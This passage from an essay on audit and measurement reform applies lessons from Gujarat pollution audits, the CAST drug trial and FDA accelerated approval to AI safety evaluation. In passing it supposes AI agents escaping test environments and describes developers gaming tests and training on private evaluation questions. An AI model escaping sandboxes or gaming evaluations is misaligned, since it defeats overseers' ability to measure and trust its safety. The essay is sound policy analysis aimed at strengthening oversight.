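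Near the end, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system. About 56 per cent of the back-check readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported about 85 per cent. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. The gap was about 5 percentage points under the new system, compared with 29 under the old one. For particulates, the soot and dust in factory smoke, *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59 per cent of plants broke the limit but standard audits cited only 7 per cent.

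Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system. So the improvement didn't come from better firms joining the experiment.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made the cuts and many were still over the limit afterwards. These plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit. The average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system.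 Capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers have good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Honest measurement seems to have worked because the regulator was prepared to act on the results. An AI audit that can't delay a release or cost anyone money would probably change much less.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the reforms depend on each other, since a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

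Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, gives no results for the larger scheme. The two-year study was also too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude.

### Could AI audits work the same way?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement for AI much like Gujarat's old one. Philanthropists and the AI companies pay for most outside assessments. Companies take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms case by case. An assessor who publishes something damaging may not get access to the next model. Assessors rarely get more than a few weeks, and often get only days.

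The paper recommends standard terms to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies. It also discusses paying auditors through insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy, but doesn't choose between them because there is so little evidence. Many of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would benefit from more auditing. They may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to want experiments like Gujarat's.

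Randomly assigning auditors would be difficult at present. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the safety of the most advanced models, and their organisations specialise. A team that tests for deception can't simply take over a biology assessment. Back-checks should be easier to adopt. In Gujarat, engineers had to go back to a chimney whose emissions might have changed since the auditor's visit, but an AI developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests on it.

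These reforms deal with auditors who report false numbers, but they don't help when an auditor accurately reports a measure that predicts harm poorly.

### The heart drugs that raised deaths

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory result or a scan, instead of how long patients live or how well they feel. Surrogates give results sooner, so a useful drug can reach patients earlier, but a drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient.

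The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, is a famous example. Some patients have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that suppressing these beats would prevent sudden death. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients took either encainide or flecainide, and 743 took a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989, after following patients for an average of ten months, because those on the drugs were dying at about 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

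*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats. Researchers then tested a third drug against a placebo in a second trial, which they also stopped early because of higher mortality.

Nobody had gamed the measure, and in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification this was a causal failure, because changing the measure did not change the outcome it was supposed to predict. Counting the heartbeats more accurately would only have made the drugs look better. The researchers discovered the harm by counting deaths, and they needed a placebo group because some heart patients would have died anyway.

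*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* also argues that doctors later read too much into CAST and avoided flecainide in heart conditions that the trial had not studied. The same caution applies to extending a good safety record to new conditions. Two years of answering questions without doing harm is weak evidence of what a chatbot would do with control of a company's computers.

### Cancer drugs approved early

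Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Cancer drugs received more than 80 per cent of these approvals between 2010 and 2020, often on evidence that tumours had shrunk or stopped growing for a while.

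Estimates of how many cancer drugs given early approval later proved beneficial depend on what each study counted. A 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, summarised in The ASCO Post, looked for longer survival or better quality of life within five years. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) counted only survival. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* counted confirmatory trials rather than approvals.

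| Study | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46 approvals, 2013–2017 | 43% showed better survival or quality of life within five years |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 approvals, 2012–2020 | 30% showed longer survival, 33% did not, 37% unknown |
| *Factors in Time to Full Approval* | 102 confirmatory trials, 1992–2022 | 33% showed longer survival; 40% of the 35 that reported quality of life showed an improvement |

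Seven of the confirmatory trials behind Liu and colleagues' figure had no results yet, according to Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024). Excluding those, about half of the approvals showed a benefit, so the figure does not mean that 57 per cent of the drugs failed.

Early approval did help some patients a great deal. Naci and colleagues estimate that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, received these drugs early and gained about 76,000 years of life. That averages five months each, but 68 per cent of the gain came from three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer. More than half of the patients took a drug for a use with no proven survival benefit. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, ranging from $26,000 for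 melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. Refusing to rely on surrogates would have avoided most of the waste but delayed the three approvals that helped most.

The later check was often weak because, in more than half of accelerated approvals, the confirmatory trial also relied on a surrogate, so the FDA was checking one proxy metric against another. Trials also ran late. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024) reports that 15 per cent of the 46 approvals still had trials under way after a median of 6.3 years, while companies or the FDA had withdrawn 22 per cent. The time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period. Congress has also given the FDA power to withdraw such drugs more quickly (Medical Xpress, 2024).

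### When the outcome is a catastrophe

An AI developer could use a similar approach for everyday qualities. For example, it could release a coding model based on its benchmark score, then check a few months later whether customers' software worked better. But this approach doesn't work for a claim that a model won't cause a catastrophe, because the check would reveal an error only after the catastrophe had happened.

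CAST gave an answer within about two years because deaths were fairly common among its patients. Measuring the risk of rare events takes far longer. If no disaster happens in n years of use, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/n. To show that the risk is below one in a thousand a year, a developer would need about 3,000 years of use without a disaster. Even a hundred similar models running safely for a year would not rule out a yearly risk of 3 per cent for each.

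Even that calculation is optimistic, because developers replace their models every few months, so most of a long safety record would describe older ones. A million people using the same model don't provide a million independent tests, because every copy has the same flaws. Developers also can't recall a model once they have published its parameters, whereas the FDA can withdraw a drug. Koyejo suggests that regulators who lack good evidence before a release could instead require it to be controlled and reversible.

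Incidents and near misses provide some of the missing evidence. The yearly risk of a disaster is roughly the number of near misses a year multiplied by the chance that one of them turns into a disaster. If AI agents break out of their test environments 20 times a year, and one escape in a thousand would end in disaster, the risk is about 2 per cent a year. People can count the escapes, but the one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

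Near misses are therefore better for finding unexpected dangers and noticing that things are getting worse than for estimating total risk. Anthropic used them in roughly this way when it raised its risk estimate after the incidents in cyber evaluations. Truong and colleagues also suggest that evaluators use incident reports to find out what their tests miss.

Few organisations are set up to collect this evidence. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found that far more effort goes into testing AI before release than into monitoring it afterwards. Experts haven't agreed on the terms for such monitoring.

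A count of incidents can also become less reliable once decisions depend on it. If a regulator fined companies for each near miss, staff would have a reason to stop reporting them, and a falling count could mean safer models or less reporting. It would probably be better to punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

### Several measures at once

A developer can raise a single score by neglecting whatever the score doesn't measure, so an obvious safeguard is to use several measures. Gasser and colleagues recommend choosing measures that constrain one another and reporting each separately. For software that screens job applicants, they would measure whether it finds suitable candidates, whether it selects similar shares of different groups, and whether it still works on new kinds of applicant.

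They object to combining such measures into one score because a gain on one can hide a loss on another. Suppose a model scores 60 each for coding, honesty and security. If its developer raises coding to 90 but lets security fall to 45, the average rises from 60 to 65. Anyone who sees the separate scores will notice the fall, and a rule that every score must be at least 55 would block the model.

Separate pass marks have drawbacks too. Developers can aim just above each one, and safe models will fail more often by chance. A safe model with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests has a 23 per cent chance of failing at least one.

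Extra measures also help less if they share errors. Suppose each test of a model's honesty is typically off by 10 points. If the errors are independent, the average of four tests is off by only 5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 7.9, and no number of tests would bring it below about 7.1. AI tests often share errors because the same team runs them all with the same software and the same amount of effort. One test by an outside team may therefore add more than five further tests by the developer.

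The evidence that using several measures helps is mostly indirect. NAEP exposed inflated state test scores because it was a separate measure with no rewards attached, and managers in experiments were less likely to confuse a measure with the goal when their pay depended on several measures. Gasser and colleagues point to NIST's six categories of monitoring, which range from security to large-scale effects on society. The list is sensible, but it isn't evidence that using it leads to better decisions.

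When measures disagree, somebody has to decide which matters most. Gasser and colleagues accept this and want several measures to constrain judgment rather than replace it. But judgment is also biased: an executive who wants to release a model can usually find a reason to discount its worst score, and Anthropic followed up only the more alarming answers in its staff survey. A company can limit this bias by writing down before testing what it will do if the measures conflict, including which scores it will give less weight because they are easy to manipulate.

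### Hidden and random tests

Random, private tests make it harder for developers to prepare only for the test, but Truong and colleagues also show how quickly this advantage can disappear as the developer learns what the evaluator tends to ask. Their upper limit on society's loss rises with the number of tasks the developer has seen. If 400 tasks matter to society and the evaluator reveals 8 in each round, by the 17th round the limit exceeds the largest possible loss and no longer guarantees anything. With 32 tasks a round, this happens by the fifth.

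That is a worst case, and real developers may learn more slowly. Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The simulated evaluator began with tasks covering only four of eight skills. If it never added the missing skills, the developer's choices moved steadily further from what society needed. If it kept correcting its tasks, the gap grew at first and then shrank. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, which Truong and colleagues describe as the default for many benchmarks. No real developer took part, so the results are a reason to run an experiment with real developers but can't replace it.

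The best practical evidence comes from other fields. Kaggle contestants could not tailor their entries to test data they had never seen, and Gujarat's back-checks caught false readings partly because nobody knew when they would happen. The dates of the regular audit visits were fixed in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly just for that day.

AI tests are harder to keep secret because an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers sends the developer the questions. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to rule out training on those questions. When they decline, a test may stay private only until its first use.

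Secrecy also makes the evaluator harder to check, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private tests can reduce public accountability. OpenAI's engineers found faulty tasks in SWE-bench because they could read them. If those tasks had been secret, developers and the public would have had to take the scores on trust. An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing its tasks after retiring them and letting a second organisation inspect the current ones, but it would need a steady supply of replacements. HELM, a well-known public collection of AI tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers produced hundreds every year.

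### Measures with an expiry date

People often keep a failing metric because nobody has to decide whether to keep it. Gasser and colleagues propose a sunset clause for every major evaluation framework, so that a benchmark would become invalid unless someone periodically showed that it still works. Reviewers would look for sudden saturation, contamination, shrinking differences between the best models, and score gains without matching real-world results.

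Gasser and colleagues consider this necessary because they think all metrics decay under enough pressure. The evidence is more mixed. ImageNet still ranked models correctly after years of heavy use, and English hospital targets did a lot of good despite the gaming. But a sunset clause can still make sense if some metrics hold up, because a sound test would pass its review and stay in use.

A fixed review date may also come too late. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for only about five months, so an annual review would have missed its failure. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For example, if an auditor concluded that a model was safe as long as it had no internet access, the finding would lapse on the day the developer connected it.

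If a test expires and a developer can't release new models until somebody approves another, the developer has a strong reason to help build one. If the requirement disappears instead, the developer gains by letting the test lapse. Deadlines also attract lobbying, as the European correction for plug-in hybrids did.

Nobody seems to have compared AI benchmarks that have expiry dates with those that don't. The FDA has adopted a related idea for medical devices that use AI. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers for a plan that sets out in advance how the software will change after approval and how those changes will be tested. This makes revision routine, though the plan is for changing the product rather than the test.

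### Pledges and laws

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models already requires the companies that sign it to have independent evaluations, provided they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier to show compliance with the AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper in January 2026.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for leading developers, auditors would see more confidential information and examine the whole company instead of one model. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues don't consider the top two levels feasible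 yet.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see much more than a team that visits for two weeks, including models used only inside the company. They might also become less independent. Duflo and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others which suggests that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Gujarat's reforms, by contrast, loosened the tie between auditor and client. A second team could back-check the embedded evaluators' work to find out whether they had grown too lenient.

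These promises are voluntary, and the companies can withdraw them. An Illinois law will require audits, but not until 2028. Until then, AI companies will mostly decide who examines their safety claims and how much those people can see.
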